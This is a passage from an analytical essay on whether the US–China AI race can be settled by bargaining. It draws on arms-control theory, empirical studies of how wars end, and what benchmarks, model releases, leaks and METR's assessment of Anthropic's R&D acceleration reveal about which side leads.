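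They are more hopeful about the situation they consider realistic, in which rivals doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it against them. A promise then only needs to reduce the rivals' fear enough to make war unattractive. This hope depends partly on rivals' ignorance, because clear proof that one country was about to gain a decisive advantage would remove the first two doubts, and its rivals might then decide to act while they still could. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel the same.

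### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals could avoid the shift by agreeing that neither will build the most dangerous systems, but each would have to check that the other was complying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because checks thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal secrets that a rival could use in a war.

An inspection can therefore cause the kind of shift Powell described. Suppose two evenly matched rivals, A and B, each expect 0.4 from a contest over a prize worth 1. If A lets B inspect its laboratories, B learns enough to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 75%. B will then demand at least 0.65, which leaves A at most 0.35. A does better to refuse the inspection and compete for an expected 0.4, even though the inspection might have corrected B's false beliefs about A.

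How much an inspection reveals depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House and RAND volume that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. States accepted inspections of nuclear power plants because the inspections revealed little about their conventional forces. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the systems. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors would learn about much more than the systems they were checking.

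In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can already see, and that states could protect their secrets by keeping military systems at other sites. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make such a project harder to detect. Because companies develop their most capable systems as commercial products, inspectors who could see a large data centre might also be unable to tell whether it was training the next product or something the agreement banned.

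Katzke and Futerman also think that inspections need not be very reliable, because each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

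This result depends heavily on the value assigned to racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival, and if it were above 10, no amount of confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman keep it low because they expect a lone racer to risk war, loss of control of its own system, and the collapse of its political institutions. A government that considered these dangers remote would assign a higher value to racing alone, and so would need more confidence in its rival.

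Even a government that takes the dangers seriously may race. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections would change its decision only if they convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

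### Deals that change who will be strong

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", could agree to make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI as a whole. Members might mark military systems with hidden digital signatures or run them on separate hardware, so that inspectors could identify them without studying everything else. But Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel can work only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage and the first country to reach AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. When those conditions hold, power does not shift far enough to cause Powell's problem, so the cartel would help least in a race that one side could win outright.

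*The IAEA Solution* models a different bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader offered money instead, it might stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to object. Sharing technology keeps the laggard able to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, which makes the pact self-enforcing. Neither side has to monitor the other perfectly.

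In the three-period example, A could share enough technology to keep B's chance of winning at 30% from the second period on, instead of letting it fall to 10%. B could then count on at least 0.5 from the last two periods, whatever A had promised. A would need to give B only 0.9 of the first prize to prevent a war, and would get 1.6 overall, compared with 1.4 from fighting. A gains by giving up some of its future strength because B then loses less by waiting.

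The technology A shares must help B defend its position without giving B much help with the work it has promised to avoid. This may be hard to arrange in AI, where the same discoveries improve many kinds of systems. Mueller argues more generally that sharing technology to reassure a rival may reduce its suspicion but also tends to make it better able to attack.

When the rewards for winning are high, rivals in the model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a laggard far behind cannot threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has little need to share anything, while a laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. Rivals therefore need some idea of how far apart they are to tell whether such a pact would hold.

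## What wars and experiments show about learning from results

The hopeful view is that results change what rivals believe about who would win, and that those changes end the contest. Most studies of war have data only on what happened in battle and when the fighting stopped, so researchers have to infer what the rivals believed in between.

### Battles and the end of wars

If battles gradually correct optimism, a war should become more likely to end as the fighting adds up. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, tested this on 379 battles from twentieth-century wars, drawn from a US Army dataset. He split the larger wars into pairs of opponents, 35 in all, and asked after each battle whether it was the last between that pair. About one in eleven was. To measure how much the two sides could have learned, he counted the days they had spent in battle.

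The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 or 40 days of battle, fell for a long stretch, and then rose steeply at the far end of the range. Other things being equal, two sides were less likely to stop fighting after 250 to 300 days of battle than after their first battle. Ramsay concludes the pattern fits screening better than a gradual correction of optimism. Some states bluff their way into a war and settle soon after an opponent calls the bluff. Those still fighting after that would have fought even if they had known everything about each other, and they may continue until one side is exhausted.

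This is evidence against the simplest form of the hopeful view, but it doesn't show that rivals in long wars have stopped learning. Suppose half of 100 wars have a 50% chance of ending after each battle. In the other half, the rivals learn slowly, and the chance rises from 5% after the first battle to 7% after the second and 9% after the third. The average chance among wars still going falls from 28% to 22% to 18%, although no single war has become less likely to end. When Ramsay controlled for each battle's war and decade, the curve kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114).

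Theory also gives a reason not to expect a steady rise. Fey's *Learning to Fight* (2015) shows that a few unreliable signals about relative strength can make even a rational state more likely to fight than if it had seen none.

Two sides may learn less from a hundred days of stalemate than from a single rout, so counting days of battle doesn't measure what they learned. Ramsay therefore also measured how surprising each battle was, by comparing each side's share of the losses in it with its share in the war so far. The chance that a battle was the war's last rose from about 8% for the least surprising battles to 25% for the most surprising, but in his main analysis he could not rule out that surprise made no difference. A rational leader with months of other evidence has good reason not to change course because of one unusual battle.

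Who was winning mattered more. Each additional net defeat for the side that had started the war raised the chance that the war would end by about one percentage point, and each net victory lowered it by the same amount. This fits the hopeful view if the side that starts a war usually overrates itself, because that side then has the most to learn from losing. It fits equally well with the older idea that success leads a side to demand more.

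The dataset has serious gaps. It mostly covers wars involving Western powers and Israel, and almost half of the battles come from the Second World War, although excluding that war made little difference to the results. It also omits naval battles, so the last battle it records in the Russo-Japanese War is Mukden, in March 1905, rather than Tsushima that May.

Alex Weisiger instead used the timing of battle deaths, which let him cover a much wider range of wars. His *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) concludes that settlement becomes more likely as fighting accumulates, and that countries are more likely to make concessions when their results have been getting worse. Short bursts of intense fighting do not have this effect. These conclusions are closer to the hopeful view than Ramsay's are, but accumulated deaths are an ambiguous measure because they wear a country down as well as giving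 it information.

*Learning from the Battlefield* also finds that some countries learn by changing leaders. New leaders with no political ties to whoever began the war are more likely to take power when it is going badly, and more likely to end it once in office. The pattern is strongest in autocracies. A government's estimate of its chances may then become more accurate without anyone changing their mind. A biased leader who explains away every defeat can therefore prolong a war only while in office.

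### Lopsided results and peace talks

Negotiations are a second sign that battle results influence governments. *Words of War*, by the political scientist Eric Min, tracks 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 day by day. Enemies were negotiating on 17% of the days of war, and about a quarter of the 189 rounds of talks ended the war. Min scored how one-sided the previous sixty days of battles had been and tested whether a higher score made talks more likely to start and to succeed.

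In wars before 1945, each additional point on this scale made talks 15% more likely to begin and made talks already under way 27% more likely to produce a settlement. In later wars, one-sided results had no clear effect on when talks began, but each point more than doubled the chance that talks would produce a settlement, with a plausible range from an 18% increase to a fourfold one.

Min attributes the difference to outside pressure. After 1945, international organisations and other governments pushed enemies into talks much more often, and the share of days with negotiations rose from 11% to 28%. Talks became weaker evidence that either side had learned anything, because a government could negotiate to please outsiders while continuing to fight. Across the whole period, a third of the rounds of talks that the warring sides sought themselves ended the war, compared with about a seventh of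 those that outsiders brought about.

Two wars between similar opponents illustrate a change in when wartime negotiations begin. In 1897, Greece and Turkey did not negotiate until the Turks had clearly shown their superiority in the field. In the 1974 war over Cyprus, outside pressure led to constant talks, but these achieved little until Turkey had made large territorial gains.

Min also reports that outsiders made half of their 151 attempts at diplomacy since 1945 in the first third of a war, and that none of these early attempts stopped the fighting. This result is partly true by definition, because an attempt that quickly ended a war would have come near the end of it, not in its first third. So it doesn't by itself show that mediators should wait until battles have revealed the sides' relative strength.

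These findings are the best support here for the hopeful view. Clear results were linked to successful talks in both periods, although the findings don't show what either side believed. Learning also explains this link more easily than exhaustion does, since a war can exhaust both sides without producing a clear winner.

How one-sided the fighting had been over the last sixty days predicted when talks would start and whether they would succeed, but how one-sided it had been over the whole war did not. This fits the theory less well, because in the earlier example of A and B, whose strength never changes, a defeat two years ago is just as informative as one last week. Leaders may reasonably give recent battles more weight if armies and tactics keep changing, since old results are then out of date, or they may simply forget the older battles. Either way, a side that has been losing for years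 could recover its optimism after two good months.

### Wars that follow a shift in power

If distrust blocks a deal, wars should last longest where the balance of strength is changing. Weisiger (2013) tested this in *Logics of War* on 103 wars between states. He measured how far the two sides' relative capabilities had shifted in the years before each war, assuming that a large past shift makes leaders worry about future ones.

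A typical war reached a settlement in about three months when the shift before it was small (the tenth percentile), but fewer than a quarter settled within two years when the shift was large (the ninetieth percentile). Large shifts also raised the predicted share of wars that ended in conquest from about 5% to more than half. Wars that were both long and intense made up only a tenth of all wars but caused 86% of battle deaths.

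Weisiger then tested whether intense fighting brings settlement sooner, as it should if battles reveal relative strength. He found no clear effect across all wars, but argued that this average mixed two kinds of war. Heavy fighting should lead to a quick settlement when rivals fight because they disagree about their strength, but not when one side fights because it fears decline. When he accounted for this difference, he found that intense fighting sped up settlement if the earlier shift in power was small and slowed it down if the shift was large.

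That result supports the hopeful view for one kind of war and the distrust view for another. But the statistical evidence for it is weak (p < 0.1), and the benefit of intense fighting shrinks quickly as the shift in the balance of strength grows. On Weisiger's estimates, the benefit is about three quarters smaller at the median shift of 0.24 on his scale than with no shift, and it disappears at about 0.32, slightly above the average of 0.28. So even on the more favourable reading, battles would noticeably speed up settlement only in wars where the balance of strength had been fairly stable.

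Weisiger's measure could reflect optimism as well as distrust, but his results fit distrust better. Rivals whose strength has recently changed may find it harder to judge who is stronger, so a large shift could lengthen a war by making them optimistic. If optimism were the only cause, heavy fighting should have been especially useful after a large shift, when there was most to learn, but Weisiger found the opposite.

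### Korea, 1950–1953

Reiter (2010) argues in *How Wars End* that governments decide when to stop fighting based on what they learn about their enemy's strength and resolve, and whether they trust the enemy to keep a settlement. The Korean War shows that battles can teach governments a lot about their enemy but sometimes do little to settle the war.

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and soon held most of the peninsula. The United States, which led the United Nations forces defending the South, at first aimed only to restore the border near the 38th parallel. In September its troops landed at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the invading army fell apart. Washington now expected to win outright and decided to unite Korea by force. Its troops crossed the parallel in October. That month the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, told President Truman that China was very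 unlikely to enter the war and that organised resistance would end by Thanksgiving.

Chinese troops were already preparing to attack. In late November they launched a huge offensive that drove the UN forces back into the South, and MacArthur reported that he faced "an entirely new war." The United States gave up trying to unite Korea by force and was now willing to accept a ceasefire near the original border.

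But the same battles had made the other side more ambitious. Chinese and North Korean troops captured Seoul in January 1951, and Beijing rejected a UN proposal for a ceasefire. The communist governments became convinced that they could not drive the UN forces out of Korea only after their spring offensives failed with terrible casualties. The two sides began talks on 10 July 1951.

In this first year the rivals behaved much as the hopeful view predicts. Each tried to win the whole peninsula, failed, and lowered its aims. But the gap between their expectations opened and closed several times rather than shrinking steadily. Inchon removed North Korea's hopes of victory and inflated America's, and the Chinese offensive then shifted optimism back to the other side.

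The war then went on for two more years, about two thirds of its total length. *Words of War* recounts that the talks broke down twice, in August 1951 and October 1952, and resumed for the last time in April 1953. The main obstacle by then was whether prisoners of war should have to go home against their will. The front line moved very little. Neither side had much left to learn about whether it could conquer Korea, and battles were a poor way to find out how long the other side would hold out over prisoners.

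The armistice followed in July 1953, but its cause is hard to isolate. Dwight Eisenhower, who had not started the war, had become president in January. Stalin, who had encouraged his allies to keep fighting, had died in March. Both sides had suffered another two years of casualties, and Washington had hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. Any of these could have led to the armistice without changing anyone's estimate of who would win.

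### Learning, exhaustion and politics

Shirkey, in *Challenges to the Study of Long Wars*, gives three reasons why researchers generally struggle to tell the explanations apart. Much of what states do in a war is consistent with several explanations. More than one person usually shapes a country's policy, and they may have different motives for fighting on. A single leader may also have several motives at once.

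Exhaustion is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Suppose two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140%, and each would lose 10% of the prize by fighting on. They keep fighting, because they can agree on a deal only if their estimates total 120% or less. If the war becomes so destructive that each would lose 25% instead, that limit rises to 150% and they can settle at once, though neither has learned anything about who would win. A historian who saw only the battles and the settlement could easily conclude that the battles had corrected the rivals' optimism.

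Rivals may also learn about costs rather than strength. *At What Price Victory?*, a study of military interventions, argues that states are more likely to withdraw without achieving their aims the further the cost of fighting exceeds what they expected. They also have to fight longer before they can estimate that cost accurately. A state that withdraws for this reason has corrected its optimism about the cost, but it may still believe it could win if it were willing to bear a higher one.

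Public opinion can produce a similar effect. *Losing on the Home Front* used surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries that had troops in Afghanistan. The timing of the interviews was unrelated to the fighting, so the study could compare people interviewed at different times. Casualties increased news coverage of the war and demand for withdrawal, and a survey experiment gave the same result. This is some of the clearest evidence that results change what people want, and it shows why a government might stop fighting even if its own view of the war had not changed. People may have wanted the troops withdrawn because they thought the war was being lost, or because the deaths reminded them of the harm it was doing.

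During a war, a country may raise fresh armies, develop a new weapon or acquire an ally. It then has private information that did not exist when the war began, which gives the two sides something new to disagree about. Each side also keeps guessing how much more suffering the other can bear, which earlier battles reveal only in part. The two sides can therefore remain uncertain after years of fighting, even if they learn all they can from past battles. When this happens, the war's length is not in itself evidence that distrust prolonged it.

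Failure can also be a reason to persist. If each assault had the same chance of success, like each pull of a slot machine, a long run of failures would show that the odds were poor. But an army may believe it is wearing its enemy down, so that each failed assault brings the breakthrough closer. Its confidence could then reasonably hold steady, or even grow, as the war drags on. Outside observers can't tell the two cases apart until the enemy either collapses or holds out. This is a particularly strong reason to expect slow learning in wars of attrition.

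Few studies try to measure uncertainty directly. Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, analysed the language of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments that American intelligence agencies prepare for the government. Bargaining theory implies that unequal adversaries should create more uncertainty than equal ones, but the intelligence analysts were at least as uncertain about equal adversaries. Much of the statistical work on wars infers what governments believed from the balance of power, and this finding casts doubt on that inference.

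### People who see their own results

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues asked volunteers how well they expected to do in a simulated conflict, then had them play it as national leaders. The players overrated their chances, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack.

This supports Blainey's premise that optimism leads to fighting. But men were more overconfident than women and also attacked more, so some other trait that differs between the sexes could have caused both. The experiment provides little evidence on whether fighting corrects optimism, because the relevant predictions came before the fighting started.

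A study of managers addresses that question more directly, and its results count against the hopeful view. David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets, in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2022), followed managers who competed repeatedly for pay and learned after each round how they had ranked. This feedback was close to ideal because it was frequent and concerned exactly what the managers were trying to predict, and they had money at stake.

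The managers stayed overconfident anyway. They predicted better results than they achieved, and they remembered their past results as better than they had been. Managers with more flattering memories also tended to make more overconfident predictions. Huffman and colleagues take this as a sign that people distort their memories to keep believing in themselves.

This is the strongest evidence here that learning can be slow even when the results are clear. The biased side in the earlier battle example misjudged defeats as they happened, blaming some on bad luck. The managers' error is worse in one respect, because a person can accept a bad result today and forget its lesson later. This error would also help explain why only recent battles predicted peace talks in the wars Min studied.

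Governments have some protection against overconfidence that the managers lacked, because they keep written records, employ people to challenge each other's assessments, and sometimes replace leaders who get things wrong. The managers also could not settle with their competitors, so the study shows only that overconfidence survives feedback, not whether it would have prevented a deal.

In at least one field, companies act on results, including those of other companies. Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) examines what drug companies do when a competitor abandons a project. A company might continue its own project because a successful drug would face one fewer competitor. But the failure also suggests that the science may not work, which is a reason to stop.

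Krieger found that the second effect was stronger. Companies became much more likely to end their own projects, especially when the failed drug used the same technology and targeted the same market. They evidently took another company's failure seriously enough to give up work they had already invested in. This is good evidence that competitors can learn quickly from results that are hard to fake.

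However, they learned mainly whether the goal could be reached, not who would reach it first. Suppose two companies each give themselves a 60% chance of being first to develop a drug. If a third company's failure persuades both that the approach works only half as often as they thought, each may lower its estimate to 30%. Their estimates now add up to 60% instead of 120%, so the mutual optimism is gone. Yet each still sees its chances relative to the other's as it did before, and neither has learned which of them is better at the work.

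## What benchmarks, product releases and leaks reveal about who is ahead

AI companies learn about each other mainly from test scores and product releases, and occasionally from leaks. How well this evidence shows who is ahead depends on how far it shares four features that make battles informative. A weak army can't easily fake a victory, and it wins less often than a strong one. Both sides know roughly what happened because both took part. The result also bears on what they are fighting over, because the side that keeps winning battles usually wins the war. Battles have these features only roughly, and most AI results lack at least one of them.

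### What a rival's top ranking proves

Suppose a developer is 80% sure that it leads its only rival, and then the rival's new model tops a public ranking. The developer should lower its confidence more if a rival that was behind would rarely manage this. If the rival would top the ranking 80% of the time when ahead and 60% of the time when behind, the developer's confidence should fall only to 75%. If the rival would still do so 80% of the time when ahead but only 10% of the time when behind, it should fall to 33%.

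The same evidence changes the rival's estimate too. Suppose the rival was also 80% sure that it was ahead, so that the two estimates added up to 160%. The weaker evidence raises the rival's confidence to 84% and barely lowers the total, to 159%. The stronger evidence raises the rival's confidence to 97% and lowers the total to 130%. If whoever is ahead is certain to win, and each side would lose a tenth of the prize by racing on, they can settle once the total is 120% or less. That would take two of the stronger results in a row, or ten of the weaker ones.

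When even weak developers often top a ranking, failing to top it reveals more than topping it. Suppose a rival would miss first place 20% of the time when ahead of a developer and 40% of the time when behind. If the rival misses, the developer's confidence that it is ahead should rise from 80% to 89%.

Because there are so many rankings, a developer that is behind can often come first on at least one and advertise that result. If it has a 5% chance of coming first on each ranking, and the results are independent, it has about a 60% chance of coming first on at least one of eighteen.

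In August 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. It scored 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but trailed both models on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI and put GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind the best American systems. Someone who saw only the CyberGym score could have concluded that China had taken the lead.

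### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American, so these estimates also roughly measure the gap between the two countries.

The simplest method is to compare scores. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models were 6% behind US models in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to the news report *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Its analysts also pointed to Chinese successes in LiveBench, a public ranking of language models.

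Others convert scores into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. Epoch AI measures the lag on its own general index. The British government's AI Security Institute did so for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

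The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, borrows a method from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

Fitting this formula to the results puts all the models on one scale. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

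CAISI repeated the exercise two months later with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking.

| Source | Chinese or open-weight model | Skills tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Best Chinese models, June 2026 | General | 6% |
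| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

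The same gap between two models can be a small percentage in score and several months in time. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which puts Kimi 8% behind by score and three months behind by date.

The estimate also depends on when it is made. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release, when it shrinks. A Chinese official who checked it just after a release and an American official who checked it just before one would get different answers, each favoring their own side.

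Months are also a poor unit when progress is speeding up. The British institute's range fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now." If the leaders improve twice as fast as before, a lag of five months covers as much progress as ten months used to, so the gap in ability can widen while the gap in time narrows. Bloomberg's falling percentage is better evidence that the Chinese companies were catching up, though such percentages also shrink when the leaders approach a test's maximum score.

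A forecast can depend on the same choice of measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best of these can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can. But it doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models, which would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. A lagging developer could find that calculation encouraging, while a leader could reply that its own progress had just sped up.

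### Tests that developers choose

The three-month and eight-month estimates partly depend on who picked the tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made the model look bad.

DeepSeek's scores were real. CAISI reran one of the company's science tests and got the same result. The company's choice of which tests to report made it look better, and a rival who checked each score would have found nothing wrong.

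A developer can also raise its score by privately entering several versions of its model in a ranking and publishing only the best result. If it enters ten equally good versions, and chance gives scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average. A competitor that enters one version gets no such advantage, and outsiders can correct for the difference only if they know how many versions each company tried.

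Another weakness of public tests is that their questions can end up in a model's training data. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on eight private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on nine public ones. Familiarity with the questions may have raised some of the public scores, but the private tests may also have covered skills at which these models are weaker.

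Z.ai's GLM-5.2 illustrates both problems. Z.ai placed its coding ability between two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model. Yet on one set of school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98%, slightly more than Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

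The mathematics scores are little help in judging who is ahead, because all three models got nearly everything right. Another of CAISI's mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds more than three percentage points. Even with honest scoring, the stronger side is only slightly more likely than the weaker one to win such a test.

Even careful testers have to make choices that affect the scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models when measuring their capabilities. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index Raschka used, has another index that scores Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed products, which can pass some requests to a fallback, according to Mozilla. A model tested this way may look weaker than it would with its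 safeguards off.

### One model, several verdicts

Keeping a benchmark's tasks private isn't enough to make its results a reliable guide to who is ahead. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second on a benchmark of office work whose tasks nobody outside the testing company had seen. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it a rating of 1,543, just behind Fable 5 at 1,574. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, so part of the result may reflect the time and money spent running the model.

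Two days later, the American and British institutes published a joint study of the same model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

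Both results were public and hard to fake. Skill at office work affects which company will earn more, and skill at hacking affects security and war. If the contest is over who will build superintelligence first, skill at AI research matters more than either. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 places Kimi K3 among the leaders in one part of that research, writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

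Observers drew different conclusions. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the model had overturned the belief that China lagged by six to eight months. He titled his own report "China has caught up in frontier AI." Mowshowitz's best guess was still a lag of six months. An American official who trusted the hacking tests and a Chinese official who trusted the office-work test could both have become more confident after studying the same model.

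A model's average lag is also a poor guide to whether it is good enough for a particular purpose. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study from October in which GLM-5.3 turned newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. That result resembles a battle more than any ranking does, because an attack either works or fails.

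### What a release leaves out

A model release is harder to fake than an announcement, especially if the model is open-weight, because anyone, including a rival, can download and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a release shows only the minimum a company can do, since the company may have a better model it has not released. Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he tracks before any released model did.

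When observers compare companies by their released products, the size of their error depends on how long each company holds its models back. Suppose A holds every model back for six months and B for one month. If their newest products are equally good, A is five months ahead. An observer who compared the products would think the two were level, and B might become much too optimistic.

A company that spends three extra months on safety tests therefore appears three months further behind, and rivals cannot easily tell whether it was being careful or having trouble. Axios describes some American laboratories slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese companies pressed on. But Z.ai, which is Chinese, also limited access to GLM-5.3 at first, so caution is not confined to American laboratories.

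A release can also make a developer look more capable than it is if the model was distilled, meaning trained on the answers of another company's model. This costs less than developing the same skills independently. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. Mowshowitz also thinks Moonshot's Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled," and that the company is further behind in initial training than in later refinement.

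If that is right, a high score shows that Moonshot can follow closely, not that it can take the lead. A company that copies well will score just below the leader whether its own research is good or poor, so rivals should learn little from the score about who will win the race. They still learn that the leader's advantage in the market may not last long.

### Evidence too useful to publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR got far more information than any rival could. Its list of that information, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on how Anthropic used its computing power, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

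METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Public releases alone would have given weaker evidence of this speed-up, since adding internal models raised one estimate of it from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

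The public got this conclusion without a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed that evidence because it could help other developers go faster. AI companies face the same difficulty as states that refuse arms inspections, because the evidence that would best prove a company's strength would also make its rivals stronger.

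A rival can trust METR's independent verdict on Anthropic more than a boast from Anthropic itself. Anthropic could remove facts from METR's report, but METR had the right to disclose any removal and whether its findings depended on the removed facts. However, the verdict concerns how fast Anthropic is improving. To work out who is ahead, a rival also needs to know its own speed and both companies' positions.

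It is also evidence about future rather than present strength, which can make a settlement harder to reach, as in the earlier example of the declining state.

Anthropic's own statements revealed less to rivals. In August the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. Its private assessment was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

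The public statement was consistent with a speed-up of either 1.3 or 1.9, and the difference would matter a great deal to a rival planning its next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

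Some well-informed outsiders had guessed too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. Anthropic had given a clue six weeks earlier, when its documentation for Opus 5.5 put the figure at 1.5 or more.

METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to everything, its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Bargaining models usually assume that each side knows its own strength and hides it from the other. Here, Anthropic was unsure what its own private information meant. Two companies in this position could show each other all their files and still disagree about who was ahead.

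### Leaks, plants and thefts

Leaked information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview indicated that it belonged to a new tier of models, called Capybara, that were larger and more capable than the company's Opus models. CAISI's later tests support the claim about capability. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.8 on eight of nine benchmarks and trailed by less than one percentage point on the other. On ExploitBench, it scored 57%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8.

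The leak was therefore right about Anthropic's progress, but a rival could easily have read too much into it, because it compared Mythos only with Anthropic's other models. In the same CAISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on four of the nine benchmarks, including one of the two hacking tests.

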